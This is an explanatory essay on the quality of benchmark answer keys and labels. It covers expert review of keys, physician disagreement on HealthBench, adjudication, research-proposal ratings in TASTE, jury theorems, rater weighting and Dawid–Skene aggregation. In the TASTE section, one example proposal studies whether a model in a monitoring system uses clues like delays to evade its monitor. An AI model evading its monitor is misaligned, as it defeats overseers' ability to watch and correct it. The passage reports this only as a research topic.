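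A very high score can also be evidence that a test's answer key is correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If the model hadn't seen the answers, nearly all of the key must be right, since a model would seldom match a wrong answer by chance. The inference fails if someone revised the key to fit models' answers, so it matters who made the corrections and whether they had seen those answers.

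### A checklist for expert-written tests

1. Have a second expert solve each question before seeing the key. Suppose this expert solves 70% of the sound questions and matches 5% of the wrong keys. Keeping only the matches would cut the share of wrong keys in the earlier examples from 21% to about 2%, and from 51% to about 7%. It would also discard 30% of the sound questions, probably including the hardest, so it is better to send mismatches to a third expert. None of them should be a close colleague of the contributor, since colleagues may share the mistake.

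2. Require evidence that someone else can check. Depending on the question, this could be a passage from a paper, the text of a rule, or a calculation that a program can run. A reviewer who had to find the relevant sentence in the Pharmacopeia might have caught the ampule question. When a key depends on unpublished experiments, the contributor should supply the data.

3. Allow enough time to verify the answer. Five minutes is enough to judge whether a question is clear and difficult, but often not whether the key is right. If the builder can't afford to verify every question, experts should fully solve a random sample and the builder should publish the error rate they find. A sample of 200 is large enough to distinguish a 15% error rate from a 5% one.

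4. Include an "uncertain" category, and record why each question is in it. Zhai and colleagues argue that leaving out a valid question merely reduces coverage, while including a faulty one distorts the results. But the valid questions that experts can't confirm are likely to be harder than average, so leaving them out makes the test easier. The builder should report scores with and without the uncertain questions.

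5. Continue to correct the test after release. The HLE organisers offered rewards for error reports and plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. People mostly report errors that cost a model points, so the builder should also recheck some questions that models "got right". Someone with no stake in the scores should decide the disputes, particularly as models become more accurate than some of the keys. Each corrected version needs its own number, and the builder should rerun older models on it. Otherwise a gain of 7 to 10 points from better keys could pass for progress in the models.

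## What to do when experts disagree

Two physicians read a chatbot's reply that recommends ibuprofen for a headache. One labels it safe and the other unsafe. A builder who needs a single label could take a vote, ask a third physician or let the two talk it over, but choosing sensibly is hard without knowing why they disagree.

Two physicians may disagree about whether a reply recommending ibuprofen is safe because one overlooked a line in which the user mentions taking warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous to combine with ibuprofen. A second look will correct that mistake. If the user never listed their medicines, one physician may have assumed there were none while the other assumed the user takes something dangerous to combine with ibuprofen. Neither made a mistake, and the builder should add the missing information or let raters answer "can't tell". If "safe" could mean safe for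 most adults or safe for anyone who might read the reply, the criterion is vague and the builder should rewrite it.

The physicians might also agree about the risk of bleeding but differ on whether relief from a headache is worth that risk. This is a difference in values, and more medical knowledge won't remove it. Or they might read the same inconclusive trials differently, in which case the accurate label is "unsettled" until someone does better research. A vote would produce a label in all of these cases, but it is a good remedy only when the disagreement comes from a slip.

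### Why physicians split on HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models handle conversations about health. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model grades the replies. To check the grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether some replies met certain criteria, such as sending emergencies to hospital and asking for details the user left out.

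*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one reply with one criterion, which the physicians labelled "met" or "not met". Most cases (94%) had two graders, and the rest had slightly more. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, a somewhat higher rate than the HLE team found among its reviewers.

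Borgohain and Mariathas then asked how much of the variation in the labels comes from who did the grading. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and modelled each label as a sum:

label = overall average + physician's tendency + criterion's tendency + remainder

Differences in how often physicians said "met" accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences in how often replies met each criterion accounted for 15.8%. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%.

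Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole remainder as noise in the physicians' judgements, which overstates the disagreement because their model has no term for the reply itself. Two physicians can agree that one reply tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, and the difference between the replies still ends up in the remainder. With yes/no labels, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs of raters disagree, which gives a rough estimate of 0.11 for the real disagreement, out of a total variance of 0.18. Real disagreement therefore makes up about 60% of the variance, and about a quarter of the remainder comes from differences between replies that the physicians agreed about.

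The 2.4% measures only how similar the physicians are in leniency. It doesn't show that they are interchangeable, or that a builder would gain nothing by looking for better ones. Suppose that 77 of 100 replies truly meet a criterion. One physician marks 77 replies as "met", of which 75 deserve it, and is right about 96 of the 100. Another also marks 77 as "met", but only 60 deserve it, so this physician is right about 66. The model would attribute no variance to them because they are equally lenient, although the second makes more than eight times as many mistakes.

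The small figure does show that dropping the harshest and most lenient graders would hardly help. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the split rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. They also found no sign that physicians split less when grading within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases graded, so they could easily have missed an effect. To find out whether some physicians are more accurate, a builder would have to test them on items with known outcomes, which HealthBench doesn't have.

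Missing information made a clearer difference. A separate group of physicians had sorted some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which gave Borgohain and Mariathas 8,526 cases to compare:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

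The odds of a split (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) are 0.15 for prompts with no uncertainty and 0.39 for prompts with missing context or ambiguous phrasing. The odds ratio is 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Prompts with real medical uncertainty have almost the same odds of a split as prompts with no uncertainty (an odds ratio of 1.01).

The physicians were grading replies, not choosing treatments, which may explain why they don't split more over questions that medicine hasn't settled. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply was right to call the evidence inconclusive. The result therefore doesn't show that they would agree about the treatment. It also doesn't prove that missing context causes the extra splits, since the criteria may differ between the groups of prompts. A builder can cheaply test whether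 missing context is the cause by adding the missing details to some of the prompts and having them regraded.

Even if that works, most of the splits will remain unexplained, because the type of uncertainty accounts for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict splits from the length and wording of the text and got an AUC of 0.58, where 0.50 is chance. So a builder can't save money by guessing which cases need a second physician. Some of the unexplained variation may come from physicians who would grade the same case differently a second time, but the data can't show this because no physician graded a case twice. In research on breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined a slide showing atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer) repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

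### How much accuracy a given agreement rate implies

If physicians split on 22.5% of cases, they agree on 77.5%. Under some strong assumptions, a builder can work out from this how often they are right. Suppose that every item has a true yes-or-no answer, that both raters are right on the same share of items, *a*, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

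agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Setting this to 0.775 and solving for *a* gives

*a* = (1 ± √(2 × 0.775 − 1)) / 2 = (1 ± 0.74) / 2

So each rater is right either about 87% of the time or about 13% of the time. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, because two people who are usually wrong about a yes-or-no question will usually give the same wrong answer. For physicians, 87% is much more plausible, but only because of other evidence about them.

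Shared errors change the answer a great deal. Imagine that both physicians learned from the same outdated guideline and give the same wrong label on 20% of the items. On the other 80%, each is right 83% of the time and their errors are independent. They agree on

0.20 + 0.80 × (0.83² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.77

of the items, almost exactly as before. But each is now right on only 0.80 × 0.83, or 66%.

Without any assumption about independence, agreement gives only a range for the raters' accuracy. On the 22.5% of items where the two raters split, exactly one of them is right. On the rest, both could be right every time or wrong every time, so their average accuracy must lie between 11.25% and 88.75%. A single label from this pool therefore can't be right more than about 89% of the time on average, and agreement alone proves little about how accurate the labels are.

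The HealthBench physicians marked 77% of cases as "met". Two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, and correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.36. Many of the criteria also concern what a good reply should do, and where the physicians' standards are the only basis for an answer, accuracy cannot be calculated.

### Votes, adjudicators and published sources

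A majority vote works well when raters make mistakes independently. If three physicians are each right 87% of the time, the majority is right about 95% of the time. With the outdated guideline, the majority of three is right only about 74% of the time, because all three are wrong on the same fifth of the items. A vote also overrules a rater who was the only one to notice the warfarin. With two raters per case, as in most of HealthBench, every disagreement is a tie.

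When two experts disagree, builders often ask a senior expert to adjudicate. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that the adjudicator's label should count as one more expert's opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided the other way. This seems right if the adjudicator has the same information as the first two experts and no better track record. An adjudicator who has more time, reads both experts' reasons or looks something up has a better claim to decide the label, though the builder still needs evidence that this makes the labels more accurate.

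Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested adjudication on chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. First-pass raters, who included medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers, marked factual errors in each section of an answer. GPT-5 then checked for errors too. When the raters disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, Cecil and Freedman sent the section both to medical experts, who adjudicated using their training, and to fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence. They sent 834 sections in total, including a few added for other reasons.

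Both kinds of adjudicator confirmed most of the suspected errors, but they weren't very consistent. Two medical experts judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. The sections were different, so this doesn't show that the medical experts were more consistent. A medical expert and a fact-checker agreed 73% of the time, with a kappa-like measure of only 0.18. Published sources can settle what a guideline recommends, but people still have to choose a source and decide whether a loosely worded sentence contradicts it.

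The choice of adjudicator also affects everyone else's scores. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged sections that contain an error according to the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's errors that were flagged.

| Reference labels | First-pass rater: precision | First-pass rater: recall | GPT-5: precision | GPT-5: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections where all first-pass raters agreed | – | – | 2% | 83% |
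| Same, plus medical experts' decisions | 87% | 21% | 90% | 71% |
| Same, plus fact-checkers' decisions | 75% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

GPT-5's flags were identical in all three rows. About 98% of them look like false alarms when scored against the first reference, but that reference contains only six errors because the first-pass raters rarely agreed that something was wrong. After adjudication, 90% of the flags count as correct.

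The adjudicated figures probably overstate how well GPT-5 did. Its flags determined many of the sections the adjudicators saw, and the adjudicators read its comments before their final decisions. Some medical experts who at first saw no error changed their minds after reading the comments. They may have learned something, or a confident but mistaken comment may have persuaded them. The adjudicators also counted some problems that the first-pass instructions had left out, such as missing information, which explains part of the first-pass raters' low recall. But Cecil and Freedman also found errors that were clearly medical and possibly harmful. When they applied the same method to another medical dataset, MedExpert, adjudicators confirmed 78% of the errors that GPT-5 had flagged and the original raters hadn't marked.

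A builder can limit the influence of comments by having adjudicators commit to a label and a reason before they see anyone else's. Giving some sections to two adjudicators, as Cecil and Freedman did, also helps, because otherwise the final label looks more certain than it is.

### Keeping the split in the label

A builder can record a dispute instead of settling it. The label for the ibuprofen reply would then be "one safe, one unsafe", and a panel of five might produce "three safe, two unsafe". This preserves the difference between a unanimous label and a bare majority, which has a large effect on scores.

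Elangovan and colleagues use a simple model to show how much disagreement among experts limits how often any one of them matches the majority label. If a share *p* of experts would choose the majority label on an item, another expert of the same kind has a probability *p* of matching it. Over 100 items where *p* is 0.9, the expert will almost always match at least 80 labels. Where *p* is 0.6, the chance of matching at least 80 is less than one in 50,000. As *p* approaches 0.5, the expert does little better than a coin toss.

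They compared the model with data from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which five radiologists had marked whether each of nine findings was present. Three other radiologists then judged the same 500 X-rays. When at least four of the first five had agreed, the new radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time. When the five had split three to two, the new radiologists matched the majority only 63% of the time, close to the 60% the model predicts.

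Combining scores for items on which experts agree and items on which they disagree can hide a model's weaknesses. For example, one CheXpert task is to tell whether a chest X-ray shows a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. On the X-rays where the first group of radiologists agreed most, a second group had an F1 of 0.98, and the best-known AI models were more than 22 points behind. Where the first group had split three to two, the models scored about 0.76 and the second group 0.72. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by level of agreement. They note that earlier research had declared models to be at expert level on CheXpert based on overall scores of 0.60 for the models and 0.62 for radiologists.

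Separate scores are a clear improvement, but the argument behind them goes too far when it treats expert opinion as the only standard. Elangovan and colleagues write that if two doctors disagree about a disease, even a coin flip "cannot be wrong", because it will match one of them. But if the patient has the disease, the doctor who said otherwise is wrong, and so is a coin that lands the same way. Similarly, a radiologist who correctly spots a faint chest tube that three of the five missed will lose a point for it. Experts and coin-tossers get similar scores on split items because they are scored against a majority, and a CT scan might show that the experts were much better. A builder also shouldn't drop the split items, because expertise may matter most on them.

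The share of experts who chose a label is different from the probability that the label is true. If five physicians are each right 87% of the time, independently, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, a three-to-two vote makes the majority's answer 87% likely, not 60%, because two votes on each side cancel out and leave one physician's vote. In practice, a split suggests that the item is harder than usual and each vote is less reliable, so the true figure is probably lower. It's best to store the individual votes, since anyone can calculate a majority or a probability from them later, perhaps giving more weight to more reliable raters.

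### What discussion and filtering did in TASTE

The remaining option is to let the experts talk to each other. The most detailed recent test of this comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic benchmark that measures whether AI models can tell good AI safety research proposals from bad ones. No answer key exists for this task, so Baig and colleagues tried to build one from the preferences of experienced researchers.

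Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about safety research. One proposal was to test whether a model working inside a monitoring system picks up clues, such as delays, that help it evade the monitor. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them rated the three proposals and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

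To see whether a researcher's preferences meant anything to anyone else, Baig and colleagues compared them with those of the two researchers who had rated the same proposals in the other pair. These are the agreement rates for proposals written for the same question:

| Reported confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
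| All | 53% | 49% |

With two options, chance gives 50% agreement. Baig and colleagues stress the rise in agreement with the other pair from 53% to 68%, which compares all preferences before discussion with only the strongly held ones afterwards. Overall agreement went from 53% to 49%, so discussion by itself didn't help. The groups are small (the 68% comes from 65 comparisons), so the drops for less confident researchers may be due to chance. But the table gives no reason to think that discussion improves labels overall.

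The recorded discussions suggest why. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements, both found the text confusing in 6%, and one didn't know of relevant earlier work in 9%. A conversation can clear up most of these. But 23% came from different expectations about how a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave, and ten minutes of talk won't show who is right about future systems. Another 21% came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. A language model sorted the transcripts, so the percentages are approximate.

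Baig and colleagues then kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had reported strong confidence about both after discussion and had rated them at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the reference label. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40. This left 92 pairs.

They estimate that humans agree with the labels 77% of the time. Many pairs combine proposals from different questions, and no other researcher had rated both. They therefore drew one rating for each proposal from the researchers in the other pair and checked which was higher. This gave an answer for 85 of the 92 pairs, and the rest were presumably tied. For the 50 pairs where one other researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%. With so few pairs, the 77% could easily be off by nine points in either direction.

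The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the others were close to chance. One reason is that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions told raters not to focus on. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels for proposals written for different questions, where fit to the question matters less. The comparison with people is also a little uneven because the researchers, unlike the models, had talked to a colleague first.

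Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Letting Fable 5 reason for longer raised its score from 48% to 60%. On 92 pairs, random guessing will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

### What selecting for agreement does to a label

Filtering clearly made the TASTE labels more predictable from other researchers' ratings. This doesn't show that the labels became closer to the quality of the proposals, because researchers can agree through shared taste as well as shared insight.

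Suppose that in 40 of 100 pairs one proposal is visibly better, and researchers agree on 36 of them. In 20 pairs the proposals are equally good but one uses a fashionable method, and researchers agree on 18. In the last 40 pairs researchers have no basis for choosing, and they agree on 20 by chance. Overall agreement is 74%. A filter that removes the last group raises agreement to 90%, but it also raises the share of labels that only record a fashion from 20% to 33%, because it doesn't separate agreement about quality from agreement about fashion.

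The ten researchers in TASTE came from one fellowship and one research centre, so they may share the same research fashions, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the group may not be representative. Baig and colleagues also chose the filters partly because these raised agreement in the same data, which may make the 77% slightly too high. The labels are good evidence of what researchers in this circle clearly prefer, which is useful to anyone who wants a model to stand in for those researchers' feedback. But a model that matches 60% of the labels may be a poor judge of research, or its choices may simply reflect different tastes.

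To find out whether a research idea is good, somebody has to carry it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers do this with ideas about language models, some written by experts and some by an AI model. Reviewers had preferred the AI's ideas before they were carried out. Afterwards, scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the experts' ideas, and the AI's advantage disappeared. The final scores were still reviewers' opinions, but the reviewers had now seen results.

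*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) relies on results alone. A model or a human expert gets a fixed AI research problem and decides which experiments to run, while a separate program writes the code. The score depends on how much compute it takes to reach a given result. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is consistent with TASTE, since designing experiments for a given problem is different from judging which safety problems deserve attention. But it shows that models can have good research judgement of at least one kind while doing badly at predicting researchers' preferences.

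### What philosophers recommend for a split panel

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it, and they have long debated what peers should believe when they disagree. Physicians on a panel who have similar track records and read the same reply are fairly close to being peers.

David Christensen defends conciliation, the view that two people who disagree should each move towards the other's opinion. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), he imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. He works out in his head that each owes $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks he should become much less confident in $43 and consider $45 about as likely. He can't dismiss the friend's answer because it differs from his own, since his own calculation is in dispute. He needs an independent reason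 to think the friend made a mistake.

Adam Elga gives another argument in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Suppose someone favours their own answer whenever they disagree with a peer, and thinks they are 70% likely to be right each time. After 100 disagreements, they would conclude that they had been right in about 70 and were therefore the better judge, even though nobody had checked any of the answers. Elga concludes that peers should give each other's views equal weight.

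Thomas Kelly takes a more steadfast position. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he objects that equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that a dose is dangerous. One physician reads it correctly and says 20%, and the other misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the equal-weight view counts them as equally reasonable, even though one misread the evidence. Kelly thinks the disagreement is some evidence that each has made a mistake, but that they have to consider it together with the evidence about the dose. The physician who read that evidence well may therefore be entitled to move less.

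A builder is not a party to the dispute, which changes what each view recommends. If two equally reliable physicians give only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", the builder can't tell which of them read the evidence well. Conciliation is therefore the more useful guide for the builder, even if Kelly is right about what the physician who read the evidence well should believe. Conciliation leaves the builder about as uncertain as before either physician gave a label, so the builder should record the item as split or send it to someone with new information.

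Kelly's point has a practical use when the physicians give reasons. If one physician cites the line about warfarin and the other turns out to have missed it, it would be silly to average their opinions or to let two more physicians who also missed it outvote the first. Most conciliationists would agree, because the cited line is an independent reason to think that someone made a mistake.

Differences in values fit neither view well. Elga notes that people on opposite sides of a dispute like abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so they don't regard each other as peers. Two physicians who weigh pain relief against bleeding differently may be in a similar position on a smaller scale. A midpoint between their values may be one that neither holds. The builder would do better to decide whose values the label should reflect and ask those people, who may well be patients.

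The debate is about what raters should believe, which can differ from what they should report. A physician who learns that a respected colleague disagrees may be right to become less sure. But if both adjust before reporting, the builder receives two similar labels and may mistake them for independent evidence. Raters should therefore record a label, a confidence level and a reason before any discussion, and the builder should keep these alongside the revised versions. Baig and colleagues collected ratings at both stages, and without the earlier ones nobody could have seen that discussion alone did not raise agreement with outside researchers.

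## Weighting and combining raters of unequal skill

The obvious way to combine several labels for an item is to count every vote equally. This can make a group of mediocre raters as accurate as an expert, or less accurate than any one of its members. Giving the better raters more weight often helps, but it requires knowing who they are, and it may not be possible to tell from the labels alone.

### When a majority beats an expert

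In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is likely to be right. His jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains in detail, concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability *p*, that *p* is more than one half, and that voters make their mistakes independently. Then the larger the group, the likelier the majority is to be right, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right. For an odd number of voters *n*,

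P(majority right) = sum, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. The sum adds up the chances of every result in which more than half the voters are right.

| Raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
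| 5 | 68% | 41% |
| 9 | 73% | 38% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 31% |
| 27 | 85.5% | 30% |

An expert who is right 85% of the time is much more accurate than a majority vote of nine crowd raters who are each right 60% of the time. The expert is barely more accurate than 25 such raters and slightly less accurate than 27. On items that mislead most people, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate. If each rater is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 25 is right about 31% of the time.

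Most datasets contain both items that raters usually get right and items that they usually get wrong. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, where a popular misconception misleads them. Each is then right 62% of the time overall, which seems to satisfy the theorem. But a majority vote of 27 such raters is right only about 79% of the time, and no crowd of them, however large, exceeds 80%.

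Raters who never speak to each other may still not be independent, because they can have learned the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Condorcet's assumptions of independence and competence tend to conflict for this reason. On items where one outdated guideline misleads everybody, for example, the remaining differences between raters may well be independent, but each rater is more likely to be wrong than right.

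The theorem also needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, so it can't show that a majority has good taste.

### How much an expert's vote should count

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that all voters are equally accurate. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group in which two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, all independently. Following one of the better two gives 90% accuracy. A majority vote with equal weights gives only 87.7%, because the weaker three can outvote the others. But if the better two decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three breaks the tie when they don't, accuracy rises to 92.7%, so even much weaker raters can help if they are given the right weight.

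To find that weight, take a yes-or-no item where both answers are equally likely beforehand. When a rater with accuracy *p* says "unsafe", that label is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if the answer really is unsafe as if it is safe. As in Goldman's formula for experts who agree, the ratios for independent raters multiply. If an expert at 90% says "safe" and *k* crowd raters at 60% all say "unsafe", then

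odds of "unsafe" = (0.6/0.4)^*k* ÷ (0.9/0.1) = 1.5^*k* / 9

With five crowd raters, the odds that the crowd is right are 0.84, so the expert is still more likely to be right. With six, the odds rise to 1.27 and the crowd is more likely to be right, though with a probability of only about 56%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each rater gets the weight

*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

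and the answer with the larger total wins. No other rule does better under these assumptions, because this one always picks the more probable answer. Shapley and Grofman prove this, and they also credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

| Accuracy | Weight | Equivalent number of votes at 60% |
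|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 11.3 |

A rater who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so a "safe" from that rater counts as evidence for "unsafe". Weighting raters by accuracy itself would give an expert at 90% only one and a half times the weight of a crowd rater at 60%. Two crowd raters could then overrule the expert, and they would be right only 20% of the time when they did.

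A rater's weight doesn't depend on who else is in the group, but the effect of that weight does. If one expert is right 90% of the time and five or fewer crowd raters are each right 60% of the time, the weighted vote always matches the expert's, so the builder has paid for crowd votes that can't change a label. Adding a sixth crowd rater raises accuracy only from 90% to 90.1%, because the crowd overrules the expert only when all six disagree with the expert. Reaching about 93% takes 27 crowd raters.

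If one label is more likely before anyone rates the answer, the builder should add the natural logarithm of that label's odds to its total. Where 90% of answers are safe, this adds 2.20 to the total for "safe", the same as the weight of an expert who is right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe answers. If that expert labels an answer "unsafe", it has a 50% chance of being unsafe.

All of this assumes that the builder knows *p*. The applicant who got 45 of 50 test items right probably has a true accuracy between 79% and 96%, so the right weight could be anywhere from 3 to 8 crowd votes. A perfect score on 20 items would give infinite weight. A simple fix is to add an imaginary right answer and an imaginary wrong one before calculating, which turns 20 out of 20 into 21 out of 22 and gives a log-odds weight of about 3.

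### Why 27 raters may be worth about four

Averaging raters' judgements removes less error when their mistakes are correlated. If each rater's error has variance σ² and every pair of raters has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

An average of *m* independent raters has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that would do as well:

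*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The same formula appears in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, on human judges. With a correlation of 0.2, 27 raters are worth 27/6.2, or about 4.4 independent ones. A hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than 5, the limit of 1/*r*. The majority of 27 raters at 60%, which reached 85.5% under independence, would then be right only about two-thirds of the time. (This is approximate, because the formula describes averages and not majority votes.)

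Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of nine language models from seven model families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of items, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

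Kohli's comparison figures for human raters are higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. These figures may be too high, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Some of the models' shared "errors" may also come from a shared definition. For instance, they called sentences contradictory more often than people did.

A panel can outperform each of its members even when it amounts to only a few independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports that a panel of 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, amounted to about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The same probably holds for people. A fourth physician who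 trained in another country with different textbooks may add more than ten from the hospital that supplied the first three.

When a builder already has clusters of similar raters, Shapley and Grofman suggest treating each cluster as one voter. If nine physicians come from one hospital and one from each of three others, the majority of the nine would count as a single vote, weighted by how often that majority is right. Measuring that accuracy is difficult because it requires some items whose answers are known.

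### Estimating skill from agreement: the Dawid–Skene method

Builders usually have far more labels than known answers, so it would help to learn who is reliable from the labels themselves. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to do this for patient records, where several clinicians may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for signs such as boredom and confusion, used the method in four steps:

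1. Use the raters' labels to make a first guess at the right label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Work out the most likely label for each item again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle down.

Here are five invented raters who have each labelled ten answers as safe (S) or unsafe (U):

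| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S | U | S | U | S | U | S | U | S | U |
| B | S | U | S | U | S | U | S | U | S | U |
| C | S | U | U | U | S | S | S | U | U | S |
| D | S | S | S | U | U | U | S | S | S | S |
| E | U | U | S | S | S | U | U | U | S | S |
| **Majority** | S | U | S | U | S | U | S | U | S | S |

A and B match the majority on nine answers, and C, D and E each match it on seven. That gives A and B a weight of 2.20 each and the others 0.85. On answer 10, "unsafe" now totals 4.39 and "safe" totals 2.54, so the label changes to "unsafe". In the next round, A and B match the labels on all ten answers and the others match on six. No more labels change, and the method stops.

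The full Dawid–Skene method gives each possible label a probability instead of making a firm guess, and it estimates separately how often a rater calls a safe answer unsafe and an unsafe answer safe. The separate estimates help with raters who are cautious rather than careless. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), three raters labelled each item, and their error rates depended on which of two categories it belonged to. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote. In another simulation, in *STABLEVAL* (2026), up to 40% of the raters were adversarial. Dawid–Skene kept its scoring errors low, while majority voting got much worse.

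But the table above doesn't show that A and B are right about answer 10, since they may share a mistake. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels" because it gives raters more weight for agreeing with each other.

A second invented case shows how badly this can go. An expert is right on all 100 answers, and two crowd raters share some of their mistakes:

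| Number of answers | Expert | Crowd rater 1 | Crowd rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | right | right | right |
| 10 | right | wrong | right |
| 10 | right | right | wrong |
| 10 | right | wrong | wrong |

Suppose an expert and two crowd raters label 100 answers as safe or unsafe. The expert is always right, and each crowd rater makes 10 mistakes alone and 10 that both share. The votes show only that all three agree on 70 answers and that each rater is the odd one out on 10. If each group has the same mix of safe and unsafe answers, the three sets of votes are interchangeable, so no method that uses only the votes can pick out the expert. If the crowd raters share 20 mistakes instead of 10, all three agree on only 60 answers, and the expert looks like the worst rater because the other two outvote them on 20. Dawid–Skene would start by estimating the expert's accuracy at 80% and the crowd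 raters' at 90%, when the true figures are 100% and 70%.

Dawid–Skene assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, but the models on Kohli's panel often made the same mistakes on the same items. This probably explains why the method does so well in simulations and did so little for Kohli's panel. Even with access to the correct answers, neither Dawid–Skene nor weighting by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

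The method also needs many items. Ahn (2026) notes in *AGORA* that on a five-point scale it has to estimate a five-by-five table for every rater, so a few hundred items leave only a few observations for each entry. Ahn's alternative uses the order of the points to reduce the numbers estimated per rater from 20 to five. On three benchmarks, it matched human ratings better than the other ways of combining scores that Ahn tested. It still assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it solves the shortage of data but not the problem of shared mistakes.

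### Weights from known answers: Cooke's classical model

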